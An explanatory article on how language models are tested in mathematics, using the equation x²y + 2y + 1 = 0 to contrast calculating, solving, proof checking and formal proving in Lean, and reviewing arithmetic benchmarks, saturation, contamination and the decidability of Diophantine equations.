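# Equation solving, proof checking and theorem proving as tests of mathematical reasoning in language models

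## How do calculating, solving, checking and proving differ as tasks?

Researchers test the mathematical ability of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in several ways. The simplest tests ask for a number. Harder ones ask whether an equation has any solution, or whether somebody's proof is valid, or for a new proof that a computer can check step by step. Results on all of these tend to appear under the single heading of "mathematical reasoning", although a system can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. One small equation is enough to show how they differ:

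x²y + 2y + 1 = 0

### Four things to do with an equation

The easiest thing to do with the equation is calculate. Substituting x = 3 and y = −1 into the left side gives 9·(−1) + 2·(−1) + 1, which is −10. This is arithmetic evaluation, because every number in the expression is known and the rules of arithmetic fix the value. The result also rules out the pair (3, −1) as a solution, but it doesn't rule out any other pair.

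Equation solvability is the yes-or-no question of whether any integers x and y make the left side zero. The equation is Diophantine, meaning that it is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients for which one wants integer solutions. This time x and y are not given, and there are infinitely many pairs to consider. If the answer is yes, a single pair is enough to prove it. If the final 1 were a 3, for instance, x = 1, y = −1 would work, since −1 − 2 + 3 = 0. Such a pair is called a witness, and anyone who can do arithmetic can check it. For the original equation the answer is no, but a list of failed substitutions, however long, does not prove this. The answer also depends on the domain, since x = 0 and y = −1/2 is a solution if fractions are allowed.

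The proof that no integers work is short. The first two terms both contain y, so the equation can be written as y(x² + 2) = −1. If x and y are integers, x² + 2 must divide −1. But x² is never negative, so x² + 2 is at least 2, and no integer greater than 1 divides −1.

Someone who receives this proof only has to check it, which means deciding whether each step follows from what came before. Checking the last line alone is not enough, because a flawed argument can reach a true conclusion, as this one does: "The product is −1, so y = −1 and x² + 2 = 1, which would make x² = −1, and that is impossible." Since −1 is also 1 times −1, the argument omits the case y = 1 and x² + 2 = −1. That case is also impossible, so the argument is easy to repair, but a strict marker should reject it as it stands.

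Someone looking for the good proof might start by trying values, but this produces only failures. A standard next step is to look at remainders, because if the left side can never be a multiple of some number n, it can never be zero. Here that method fails for every n. When n is odd, x = 0 and y = (n − 1)/2 make the left side exactly n, and when n is even, a suitable odd x makes it a multiple of n. The proof depends on noticing that y can be taken out as a common factor, and then thinking about divisors. Both ideas look obvious once they are written down, but the person proving the theorem has to find them, while the person checking the proof only has to read them.

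### What counts as an answer

| Task | What the system receives | What it must produce | How an answer earns its mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | An expression and a value for every letter | A number | It matches the known value |
| Solving | An equation and a domain, such as the integers | Yes or no, sometimes with a witness | It matches the known answer; a witness must also survive substitution |
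| Checking | A statement and a purported proof | A verdict, sometimes with the place of the first error | It matches the verdict of experts |
| Proving | A statement | A proof | A person, a model or a program finds every step valid |

Comparing an answer with an answer key takes little effort, which explains much about which tests came first. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) point out that each problem in GSM8K and MATH, two widely used benchmarks, has a single number or expression as its solution. They add that almost all problems in the AIME, an American school competition, have numeric solutions, but none of the Millennium Prize Problems do. Answer keys are less reliable for yes-or-no questions because guessing is easier. Few people would guess a numeric answer such as −10, but random guessing scores about half on a balanced test of solvability or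 checking. A proof is very hard to guess, but it has no answer key. One theorem can have many correct proofs, so a person or program has to read each proof submitted.

Another advantage of calculation is that it can follow a procedure that always finishes. A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm stops with the right answer for every question in the class. Arithmetic evaluation is decidable. So is the question of whether ax + by = c has integer solutions, for nonzero integers a and b and any integer c, because it has them exactly when the greatest common divisor of a and b divides c. The same question for all Diophantine equations is undecidable. The term applies only to classes, so a single equation such as x²y + 2y + 1 = 0, which has no integer solutions, is not undecidable.

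### Formal statements, formal proofs and the kernel

A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write mathematics in a formal language, precise enough for a computer to interpret, and in which the computer checks the proofs. Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are examples. The one that appears most in work on language models is Lean, a project that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. In Lean the claim about the running example looks like this:

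```
import Mathlib

theorem no_integer_solution :
    ¬ ∃ x y : ℤ, x ^ 2 * y + 2 * y + 1 = 0 := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main shared library. The keyword `theorem` introduces a claim, `no_integer_solution` names it, and the claim follows the colon. The sign `¬` means "it is not the case that" and `∃` means "there exist". `x y : ℤ` makes x and y integers, and the comma after it means "such that". In the equation, `^` marks a power and `*` marks multiplication. The proof goes after `:= by`. ZIB's *tech getting started* (2024) explains, for a similar example, that `sorry` is a placeholder for a proof not yet written.

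All of this except the placeholder is a formal statement. A formal proof is what replaces `sorry`:

```
  rintro ⟨x, y, h⟩
  have hd : x ^ 2 + 2 ∣ 1 := ⟨-y, by linear_combination h⟩
  have hle : x ^ 2 + 2 ≤ 1 := Int.le_of_dvd (by norm_num) hd
  linarith [sq_nonneg x]
```

The argument is the same as before. The first line introduces integers x and y, with the assumption, named `h`, that they satisfy the equation. The proof then shows that x² + 2 divides 1 (`∣` means "divides"), with −y as the other factor. A divisor of 1 cannot exceed 1, so x² + 2 ≤ 1, which is impossible because squares are never negative. Commands such as `rintro` and `linarith` are called tactics. Each one changes the goals that remain to be proved, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

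Mathematicians use the word "theorem" both for a statement and for a statement together with its proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) contrasts this habit with Lean's strict separation of the two. Lean processes the whole statement before the proof, so, according to its reference manual, a change to the proof cannot unintentionally change the statement. This does not ensure statement fidelity, which means that the statement expresses what its writer meant. If someone had typed `ℕ`, the natural numbers, instead of `ℤ`, the theorem would still be true, but only for the trivial reason that the left side could never be less than 1.

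Tactics can be elaborate programs, and programs have bugs, so Lean does not rely on tactics being correct. Every tactic has to build a piece of an expression in a much simpler core language, and a small program called the kernel then checks the finished expression. This is a type check, like those in many programming languages. In those languages each expression has a type, such as "integer" or "text", and code that mixes types up will not run. In Lean a statement is itself a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. Yang and colleagues explain that checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the type it should have.

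A small kernel gives a sceptic less to trust. The guide *What is the kernel?* calls this the de Bruijn criterion, under which one can ignore how the proof was found, including any bugs in the search, and rely only on the checker that examines the result. Developers have written independent versions of Lean's kernel in Rust and in Lean itself, and Lean's manual encourages more of them for cross-checking. Cross-checking is useful because a kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 the developers fixed one through which, according to the release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could make the kernel accept any theorem.

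Mathlib supplies mathematics that a proof can use without proving it again. In the example, it provides `sq_nonneg`, the fact that squares are not negative, and the tactics `linarith` and `linear_combination`, which handle routine algebra. At the end of 2024 it contained 82,847 definitions and 161,483 theorems, according to Yang and colleagues. By November 2026 it had more than two million lines of code. According to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and some research topics.

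### Two meanings of "proof verification"

The phrase "proof verification" is confusing because researchers use it for two different activities. Yang and colleagues use it in a single paper both when asking whether a language model can reliably find errors in a proof written in ordinary prose and when describing the mechanical check inside a proof assistant. It is clearer to call the mechanical check "kernel checking" and a language model's own verdict "proof judging".

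A model acting as judge may pass the faulty argument with the forgotten case, perhaps because the conclusion is true, or because the gap is so easy to fill that the model fills it without comment. Someone writing the same argument in Lean would be left with an open goal for the case y = 1 and x² + 2 = −1, and Lean would report an error until a proof dealt with it. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, therefore argues that a model's critique does not count as the same quality of evidence as a proof assistant's check. Proof judging does have the large advantage of working on mathematics as people write it, whereas the kernel can check only a formal proof that somebody has already produced.

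### Machine proof before language models

Computers could produce proofs long before they could converse. *The Logic Theory Machine*, a 1956 RAND Corporation report by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, described a program for finding proofs in symbolic logic. The program used heuristics, rules of thumb that resembled the methods people use to solve problems, rather than trying every possibility in order. It proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

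Logicians had traditionally kept each step of a deduction small enough for a person to grasp at once. In 1965 John Alan Robinson observed in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* that machines don't need such small steps, and he replaced the usual collection of them with one powerful rule, resolution. In its simplest form, resolution takes "A or B" and "not A or C" and concludes "B or C". To prove a statement, a program assumes that the statement is false and applies the rule repeatedly until it reaches a contradiction. Robinson proved that for first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists") this procedure always finds a contradiction if one exists. If none exists, the program may run forever. Robinson also acknowledged that the simplest version of the procedure was quite inefficient, and searching well has remained difficult ever since.

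The work then split into two branches. One developed automatic provers, such as E and Vampire, which take a statement and search for a proof without further help, and solvers such as Z3, which handle restricted classes of question very fast. Lean's tutorial notes that such automated systems often give up guaranteed soundness for power and speed. The other branch built proof assistants, in which a person supplied the ideas and the machine checked every detail. Nicolaas de Bruijn began Automath, an early system for checking mathematical texts, in 1967, and Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF introduced the protected kernel in the 1970s. The two branches were never fully separate. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool, for example, sends a goal to automatic provers and then tries to rebuild whatever they find as a proof that Isabelle's own kernel will accept. In 2014, Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk still thought,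 in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, that cooperation between person and machine was likely to be the only way to formalize most non-trivial theorems. That judgement now looks dated, because a language model can take the user's role. Taylor reports that since early 2026 mathematicians have been getting models to write formal versions of whole research papers with little human input.

### Reading a score

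Because the kernel needs very little computation to reject bad proofs, a model can try the same theorem many times and keep whichever attempt succeeds. Papers therefore often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. This score depends heavily on k. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 5% for one attempt and about 96% for 64. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of proving the theorem. What counts as one attempt also varies. Jiang and colleagues list one system, COPRA, that allows up to 100 queries to the underlying model in a single attempt.

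A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. This has happened to miniF2F, a collection of formal statements drawn largely from school competitions. The system Seed-Prover has solved 243 of the 244 problems in the benchmark's test half.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, which makes it hard to tell whether the model solved a problem or recalled the answer. Models learn from text gathered across the web, so any benchmark that has been public for a while is at risk. The organizers of the AIMO Progress Prize, a contest for mathematical AI, avoided most of that risk by using newly written problems and keeping them private until the evaluation. NuminaMath, the model that won in July 2024, solved 29 of the 50 problems.

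## What changes when a test moves from calculation to solving and proving?

### What arithmetic tests measure

The purest arithmetic tests give a model two numbers and ask for their sum or product. A tester can generate unlimited new problems, compute the answers automatically, and make the test harder by using longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2025 on addition, with 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. The models were told to write only the answer. Every model working without a code tool became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most of them already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

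Most of the models' addition errors are of two elementary kinds. In the first, the model adds as if it had written one number a few places too far to the left or right. In the second, it gets a carry wrong in a column where the digits add up to exactly 9 or 10. These columns are hard for a model that writes its answer from left to right, because carries move from right to left. For instance, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999 but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the numbers being added. The two kinds together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

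The carry errors looked random and independent of each other. If a model fails on each borderline column with probability p, it gets a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 − p)^n. With a 2% failure rate and 20 such columns, it would get about two sums in three right. If so, a model may have the right procedure and still fail long sums because it isn't reliable enough at each step. GPT-5 also did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and GPT-5's software splits a long number into groups of three digits, so other lengths leave one or two digits over at the end. A score on long addition therefore depends partly on how the software splits numerals, which has nothing to do with mathematics.

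Multiplication is harder because a middle digit of the product depends on many pairs of digits. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained two small open models on products of three- to five-digit numbers and scored each digit of the answer separately. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy in the middle fell to about 10%. There are shortcuts for the first and last digits. In 27 × 38, the last digit depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, and the leading digits of the factors largely determine the leading digit of the product. Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn such shortcuts rather than the multiplication algorithm.

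More recent small models also get products partly right. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five of them on 16,991 multiplication problems, with numbers of up to three digits by four. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. When the open model Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show this second pattern, so it probably reflects Qwen more than language models in general.

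Neural networks can still learn to multiply. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network with only 321 adjustable parameters that multiplies without error, even on numbers 683 times longer than those it was trained on. Its designers laid out the digits so that each step involves only neighbouring cells, as in long multiplication on paper. The individual steps are easy, but doing many of them at once or in an awkward order causes trouble.

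### Written steps and calculators

Models usually do better if they write out intermediate results before the answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Without it they have nowhere to keep partial results. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* gives this as the reason that networks with two to twelve layers all scored under 1% when multiplying four-digit numbers after standard training.

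Written steps help only if each one is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a tiny model that learned to split 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3). It could multiply single digits, count the zeros correctly and add two numbers almost perfectly. But the format required it to sum as many as nine terms in one unwritten step, and it scored zero on multi-digit multiplication. Larger models can also make mistakes when adding partial products. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B correctly breaks 62 × 79 into 558 + 4340 but then gives the total as 4858 instead of 4898. Writing more does not always help either. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports the fewest errors at an intermediate length of reasoning on two standard benchmarks.

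A model that can run code doesn't have to do arithmetic itself. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution still made some errors because it sometimes skipped the tool or miscopied its answer. An arithmetic test of such a model therefore mostly measures whether it uses the tool.

The best current models can multiply long numbers correctly at least some of the time. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check updated in June 2026, poses seven multiplications five times each, from 12 × 12 up to a product of two nine-digit numbers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 correctly, but the check states no rule about tools, so they may have used a calculator. According to the original results, no model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025. However, the answer key for that problem was wrong because the JavaScript program that produced it had rounded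 the 18-digit product, so a correct answer may have been marked wrong.

### Word problems

Word problems present a calculation as a story. GSM8K, the best-known collection, has 1,319 grade-school problems in its test set. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) follows a common scoring rule, in which a program compares the last number in the model's output with the reference answer. For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the program checks whether the final expression is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer, and it does not check the reasoning in either case.

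*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) objects that a score based on final answers mixes understanding the language, planning the solution and doing the arithmetic, so it doesn't show which of them failed. For example, *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) prints a solution to a problem about two daughters planting flowers in which every step is right, including the last, 10/2 = 5, but the final answer is given as 6. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to work out how many six-seat buses would carry 67 classes of 66 students. It answered 738, although 4,422 divided by 6 is exactly 737. The model may have added a bus because textbook bus problems often require rounding up. Both answers score zero, although the first error seems to be a slip in writing down the result and the second a failure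 to understand the problem.

GSM8K and MATH no longer separate strong models. Deng and colleagues described GSM8K as saturated in 2024, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists both among the benchmarks on which the best scores have passed 90%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues collected scores on MATH-500, and the top five range from 98.2% to 99.2%, a gap of five problems. The last few points on GSM8K may not mean much, because the original test contains errors. A corrected version, GSM8K-Platinum, removes 110 problems as ambiguous or flawed and fixes wrong answers in the key.

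### Calculating and solving side by side

Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, tested the same four models on calculations and equations. They wrote a template for each of three kinds of problem, generated ten problems from each template, and ran every model three times on each problem. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 30.

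| Model | Products of five-digit numbers | Quadratic word problems | Diophantine equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 25 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 30 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| OpenAI o1 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but the pattern is still instructive. DeepSeek-R1 solved every quadratic problem and two thirds of the Diophantine ones but got only 4 products right, and GPT-4o also did far better on equations than on products. Zhang and Graf attribute R1's failures on the products to "overthinking", meaning that it went over its intermediate steps so much that it missed what the answer needed. The result is odd because DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, got 28 products right. It may not be a fluke, though, since V3 also beat R1 in the 2025 round of *LLM Mental Math*.

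The size of the numbers explains part of the pattern, because the study compared a large calculation with small algebra problems. Each quadratic problem gave the sum and product of two different two-digit numbers, with the sum no greater than 100, and asked for the numbers. If the sum is 50 and the product is 609, the numbers are the roots of t² − 50t + 609 = 0, which are 21 and 29. Solving this takes little arithmetic, whereas multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand takes 25 single-digit products and a long addition. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* measures the load of a multiplication as its total number of digits times its number of non-zero digits, and finds that accuracy is often close to zero once the load exceeds 100. Two five-digit numbers without zeros have ten digits in total, all non-zero, so their load is exactly 100.

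The Diophantine items all had the form px^a = qy^b, where p and q are different primes no greater than 11 and the exponents a and b have no common factor. For example, x = 6, y = 12 solves 2x³ = 3y², because both sides equal 432. Every equation of this form has infinitely many solutions in positive integers. Zhang and Graf checked each answer by substituting it into the equation, and they marked any response that there was no solution as wrong. The items therefore tested the ability to find a solution. None required a model to discover or prove that an equation was unsolvable.

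The thirty answers per cell also come from only ten problems, so they are weaker evidence than answers to thirty separate problems would be. A model could have caught many of its own errors by substituting its proposed solution back into the equation. When Zhang and Graf had two models discuss each problem, DeepSeek-V3's score on the Diophantine items rose from 21 to 30.

### The argument for greater abstraction

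Most people would say that solving an equation or proving a theorem is more abstract than multiplying. Amjad and colleagues similarly distinguish arithmetic, which follows fixed rules, from mathematical reasoning, which requires many steps of deduction and often the construction of a proof.

1. A calculation concerns particular numbers, while solving and proving concern every object of some kind.
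2. A fixed procedure settles every calculation, but no single procedure settles every equation or every proposed theorem.
3. So a system cannot succeed at solving and proving just by executing a procedure that it has learned.

The running example, x²y + 2y + 1 = 0, seems to support this. Evaluating the left side for one pair of numbers only required following rules, but ruling out every pair required an idea. Only the claim about procedures can be tested directly with mathematics.

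### What theory says about difficulty

Evaluation is easy. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products, or 10,000 for two 100-digit numbers, which a computer can do almost instantly. Deciding whether an equation has a solution ranges from easy to impossible, depending on the class of equation.

Linear equations in two unknowns are among the easy cases. The equation 6x + 10y = 7 has no integer solutions because 2 always divides the left side but does not divide 7. If 8 replaces 7, x = 3 and y = −1 is a solution. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor quickly even for enormous coefficients, so this divisibility check is always practical. An equation in one unknown is also manageable, since any nonzero integer solution must divide the constant term. For x³ + 2x + 5 = 0, the only candidates are 1, −1, 5 and −5, and none of them works.

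Given natural numbers a, b and c, are there natural numbers x and y such that ax² + by = c? Trying every possible x will always settle the question, because ax² cannot exceed c, but if c has a hundred digits there may be about 10^50 values to try. Adleman and Manders (1978), in *NP-complete decision problems for binary quadratics*, proved that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short witness that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every other problem in the class. Here the witness is the pair x and y, which takes a couple of multiplications to check but may take an impossibly long search to find.

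In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution in integers. This was the tenth of his 23 problems, and Stoll (2010), in *How to Solve a Diophantine Equation*, infers from the wording that Hilbert expected such a process to exist. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that none exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. They showed that for any computer program one can write down a Diophantine equation that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops. An algorithm for Hilbert's problem could therefore tell whether any given program will stop, but Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

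The proof still allows algorithms for particular classes of equations. Bayer, David and colleagues (2025) note in *Diophantine Equations over Z* that equations of degree two are decidable, however many unknowns they have. For equations with two unknowns and higher degrees, algorithms cover only some cases. Bayer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm exists for the class of equations with up to 11 unknowns and degree up to 1.69 × 10^63, though that limit is far above the degree of any textbook equation.

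Within the general problem, showing that an equation has a solution is very different from showing that it has none. Stoll illustrates this with sums of three cubes, where the cubes may be negative. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 29 has the solution (3, 1, 1), which takes a minute or so to find. For 30, the smallest solution has numbers of nine and ten digits, and a computer search found it in 1999. For 31 there is no solution, because a cube always leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9, so a sum of three cubes can never leave a remainder of 4, as 31 does. Trying one triple after another would eventually find solutions for 29 and 30, but for 31 the search would never end.

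### Why proofs are easier to check than to find

Proofs have the same asymmetry. A formal proof is a finite text, so a kernel can check it mechanically and finish. In principle, one can also find a proof by generating every string of symbols, shortest first, and having the kernel check each one. This method will eventually reach a proof if one exists, but it is hopeless in practice. The Lean proof that x²y + 2y + 1 = 0 has no integer solutions is about 150 characters long, and with an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 10^300 strings of that length. If the statement has no proof, the search never ends. Robinson's resolution method searches far more efficiently but has the same limitation.

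Better search cannot remove the limitation entirely. Suppose a formal system never proved anything false and could prove every unsolvable Diophantine equation unsolvable. Then one could run two searches in parallel, one for a solution and one for a proof that none exists. One would always succeed, so together they would be the process Hilbert wanted. No such process exists, so every formal system that never proves anything false leaves some unsolvable equations without a proof that they are unsolvable.

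### Objections to the argument

The theory supports the claim that no single procedure settles everything. But this supports the conclusion less strongly than it appears to, and the other parts of the argument also have problems.

Solving doesn't always concern every object of a kind. Showing that an equation has no solution does, but showing that it has one takes only a single example, and all of Zhang and Graf's Diophantine items were of this second sort. Calculation is also more general than the argument implies. Each exercise concerns particular numbers, but the multiplication algorithm applies to all numbers, so a model that has learned it has learned something general. If Deng and colleagues are right that their models learned shortcuts instead, those models failed to generalize on a task that supposedly requires no abstraction.

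Undecidability applies to Diophantine equations as a whole, but the equations in school tests, and many in competitions, come from classes with known methods. Zhang and Graf's items, such as 2x³ = 3y², are an example. To solve this equation, one can look for an x and a y whose only prime factors are 2 and 3, and make the powers of each prime agree on both sides. If x contains 2 to the power i and y contains 2 to the power k, then 1 + 3i = 2k, which i = 1 and k = 2 satisfy. For the prime 3, with powers j and l, the condition is 3j = 1 + 2l, which j = l = 1 satisfies. Hence x = 2 × 3 = 6 and y = 4 × 3 = 12. Both conditions are linear equations in two unknowns, and they always have solutions when the original exponents have no common factor. A student could learn this method as a recipe, and a model that followed it would be carrying out a routine procedure very much like long multiplication.

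Checking formal proofs fits the argument even less well, because one procedure covers every case. The kernel can check a proof in number theory without any insight into the subject. Proofs in ordinary prose, however, leave out steps, and a reader has to decide whether the gaps can be filled, which sometimes means finding a small proof. Judging a prose proof therefore takes some of the same ability as proving, though less of it.

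A model can also pass a test by recall or search instead of insight. A table of answers would pass any test with a fixed list of problems, and contamination may give a model something like that table. Researchers try to detect this by renaming or altering the problems. Search can work when there are few possible answers. In the quadratic word problems, a given sum leaves at most 40 pairs of numbers to try, so a model could get full marks without any algebra.

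The most basic difficulty is that a language model is a computer program, so in one sense it is always "executing a procedure". Matiyasevich's theorem rules out a program that answers every question correctly, but it allows one that answers most of the questions people actually ask, or one that finds proofs mathematicians have failed to find for decades.

A solver cannot count on any one method to prove that an unfamiliar equation has no integer solutions. Checking remainders proves it for x³ + y³ + z³ = 31 but not for x²y + 2y + 1 = 0. The solver has to choose a method, notice when it isn't working and try another, without knowing whether the next will work. Calculation never requires this. If one textbook method solves every item in a test of solving or proving, that test doesn't require it either and is still essentially a test of calculation. A better test would use new equations that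 need a variety of methods, and would include some with solutions and some without.

### Do the four tasks form a ladder?

Amjad and colleagues describe mathematical reasoning as having several levels, from arithmetic through algebra and word problems to formal theorem proving. A person who can work at one level has usually mastered the levels below it. Bie and colleagues remark that human mathematical skills are strongly ordered, with arithmetic as part of the foundation.

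Models' scores don't reliably follow the expected order of difficulty. The o1 scores of 30, 30 and 25 are consistent with it, but GPT-4o's 2, 25 and 8 and DeepSeek-R1's 4, 30 and 20 are not. In 2025, language models from Google and OpenAI won medals at international mathematics competitions, while leading models from both companies got long additions wrong. The versions were not necessarily the same, so this comparison is looser than Zhang and Graf's. An order of difficulty among tasks also means little unless the size of the problems is fixed. With two-digit factors instead of five-digit ones, GPT-4o's scores might well have come out in the expected order.

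Checking a witness requires evaluating an expression, and most proofs contain some calculation. But a system can hand that work to another tool. The tactic `norm_num` handles numerical facts inside a Lean proof, and a chatbot with a code tool can multiply by running a program. Weak arithmetic is then inconvenient but need not prevent a system from proving theorems.

Jiang and colleagues similarly distinguish between theorems from a benchmark, tasks within an existing library of formal mathematics, projects that formalize a whole body of work, and claims to have solved open research problems. They argue that each calls for its own kind of evidence and that the four are not successive levels on a single scale of capability. The same goes for calculating, solving, checking and proving. A high score on one is a reason to test the others but can't replace those tests.

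Mathematicians who are skilled at proof can still make mistakes in calculation. When Bayer and colleagues first submitted their paper on undecidable equations, the enormous numbers in their main theorems were wrong because they had made mistakes while copying a long list of bounds by hand into the mathematics program Mathematica. They became confident of the figures only after proving them formally in Isabelle.

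## Can language models decide whether an equation has a solution?

In 2026 language models helped mathematicians settle whether dozens of equations have integer solutions, questions that had been open for years. Nearly all of the equations have none, which is usually harder to prove than that a solution exists.

### A "yes" needs one witness

In August 2021 this equation had defeated the users of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, for several weeks:

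x(x² + y² + 1) = z³ − z + 1

Grechuk (2021), in *The smallest equations I cannot solve*, offered an equation to readers as a challenge. Attempts to prove that it had no solution failed. Then Andrew Booker found one: x = 4,280,795, y = 4,360,815 and z = 5,427,173. With these values both sides equal 159,853,075,729,024,799,545, which proves that the equation has a solution, regardless of how Booker found it.

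Remainders can narrow a search like this. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs mathematical benchmarks, points out that if x³ + y³ + z³ = 114, then x, y and z must each leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. That rules out 26 of every 27 triples, but infinitely many remain.

Some solutions are far too large for any direct search to find. *On the shortest open cubic equations* (Grechuk and Ratcliffe, 2026) gives a solution of y² + 7xyz + 3x³ − 2 = 0 in which z has 44 digits. Rough estimates had suggested that solutions of this equation exist but are very rare, with the number below a limit B growing only like the logarithm of B. By such an estimate, raising the limit from a million to a billion adds only as many expected solutions as raising it from a thousand to a million, so a long search that finds nothing is little evidence that no solution exists.

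For other equations, a long run of failed searches is strong evidence that there is no solution. The estimates for 7x³ + 2y³ = 3z² + 1 suggested that it had either many solutions or none, so when searches among small numbers found nothing, the most likely answer was none. Nobody had proved this until Grechuk and Ratcliffe did in 2026. A language model could use such estimates to guess the right answer for many equations without being able to prove it.

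### A "no" needs a proof

Grechuk and Go (2026), in *Certifying non-existence of integer points on curves*, prove that the following equation has no integer solution:

2y³ + xy + x⁴ + 1 = 0

*A systematic approach to Diophantine equations* (Grechuk, 2026) still listed it as open in January 2026. The proof is short and relies on one classical fact, that every odd positive divisor of a number of the form n² + 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For instance, 8² + 1 = 65 has the divisors 1, 5, 13 and 65.

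To see why, suppose that n² + 1 had a prime divisor p that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. Then n² and −1 would leave the same remainder on division by p. Raising both to the power (p − 1)/2, which is odd for such a prime, n^(p−1) and −1 would also leave the same remainder. But n^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 by Fermat's little theorem. So every odd prime divisor of n² + 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and so do products of such primes.

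Now suppose that some integers x and y satisfy the equation.

1. If x were even, every term except the final 1 would be even, and the sum could not be zero. So x is odd. Then x⁴ + 1 is even, which forces xy, and hence y, to be even. In fact y must leave a remainder of 2 on division by 4, because x⁴ + 1 leaves 2 and 2y³ leaves 0.
2. If y were zero or positive, the left side would be positive. So y is negative.
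3. The equation can be rewritten as (−y)(2y² + x) = (x²)² + 1. The factor 2y² + x is odd and positive, so by the classical fact it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. Since 2y² is a multiple of 4, x leaves a remainder of 1 as well.
4. The equation also implies that (x − y)(2y² + 2xy + 2x² + x) = (x² + x)² + 1. The second factor equals y² + (x + y)² + x(x + 1), which is never negative for integers, so x − y is positive. It is also odd, so it must leave a remainder of 1. But x leaves 1 and y leaves 2, so x − y leaves 3.

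This contradiction rules out every pair of integers at once. Anyone can verify the last step by multiplying out the brackets, but the choice of x − y isn't obvious. One clue is that setting y = x in the left side of the equation gives x⁴ + 2x³ + x² + 1, which equals (x² + x)² + 1. By polynomial division, the left side is therefore a multiple of x − y plus (x² + x)² + 1. Grechuk and Go look for expressions like x − y that leave a remainder of the form U² + dV², where d is usually a small number such as 1, 2 or −3. Each value of d restricts the possible divisors in a different way.

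### The smallest open equations

The equation that Booker solved and many others come from a project to solve Diophantine equations in order. In 2018 a MathOverflow user called Zidane asked which unsolved Diophantine equation is the smallest, and proposed a way to measure size. If an equation has terms with coefficients a₁, …, aₖ and degrees d₁, …, dₖ, its size is

h = |a₁|·2^d₁ + … + |aₖ|·2^dₖ

An equation's size is the total obtained by replacing every variable with 2 and making every coefficient positive. The running example, x²y + 2y + 1 = 0, has size 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. If equations that differ only in the names of their variables count as the same, there are only finitely many of each size, so one can work through them in order of size. Grechuk started doing so in 2021.

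Up to size 12, every equation in the list either has an integer solution that is easy to find or has none for an obvious reason, such as having no real solution. According to Grechuk and Go, the running example, x²y + 2y + 1 = 0, is the smallest equation that passes the test for real numbers and the test for remainders on division by every n but has no integer solution.

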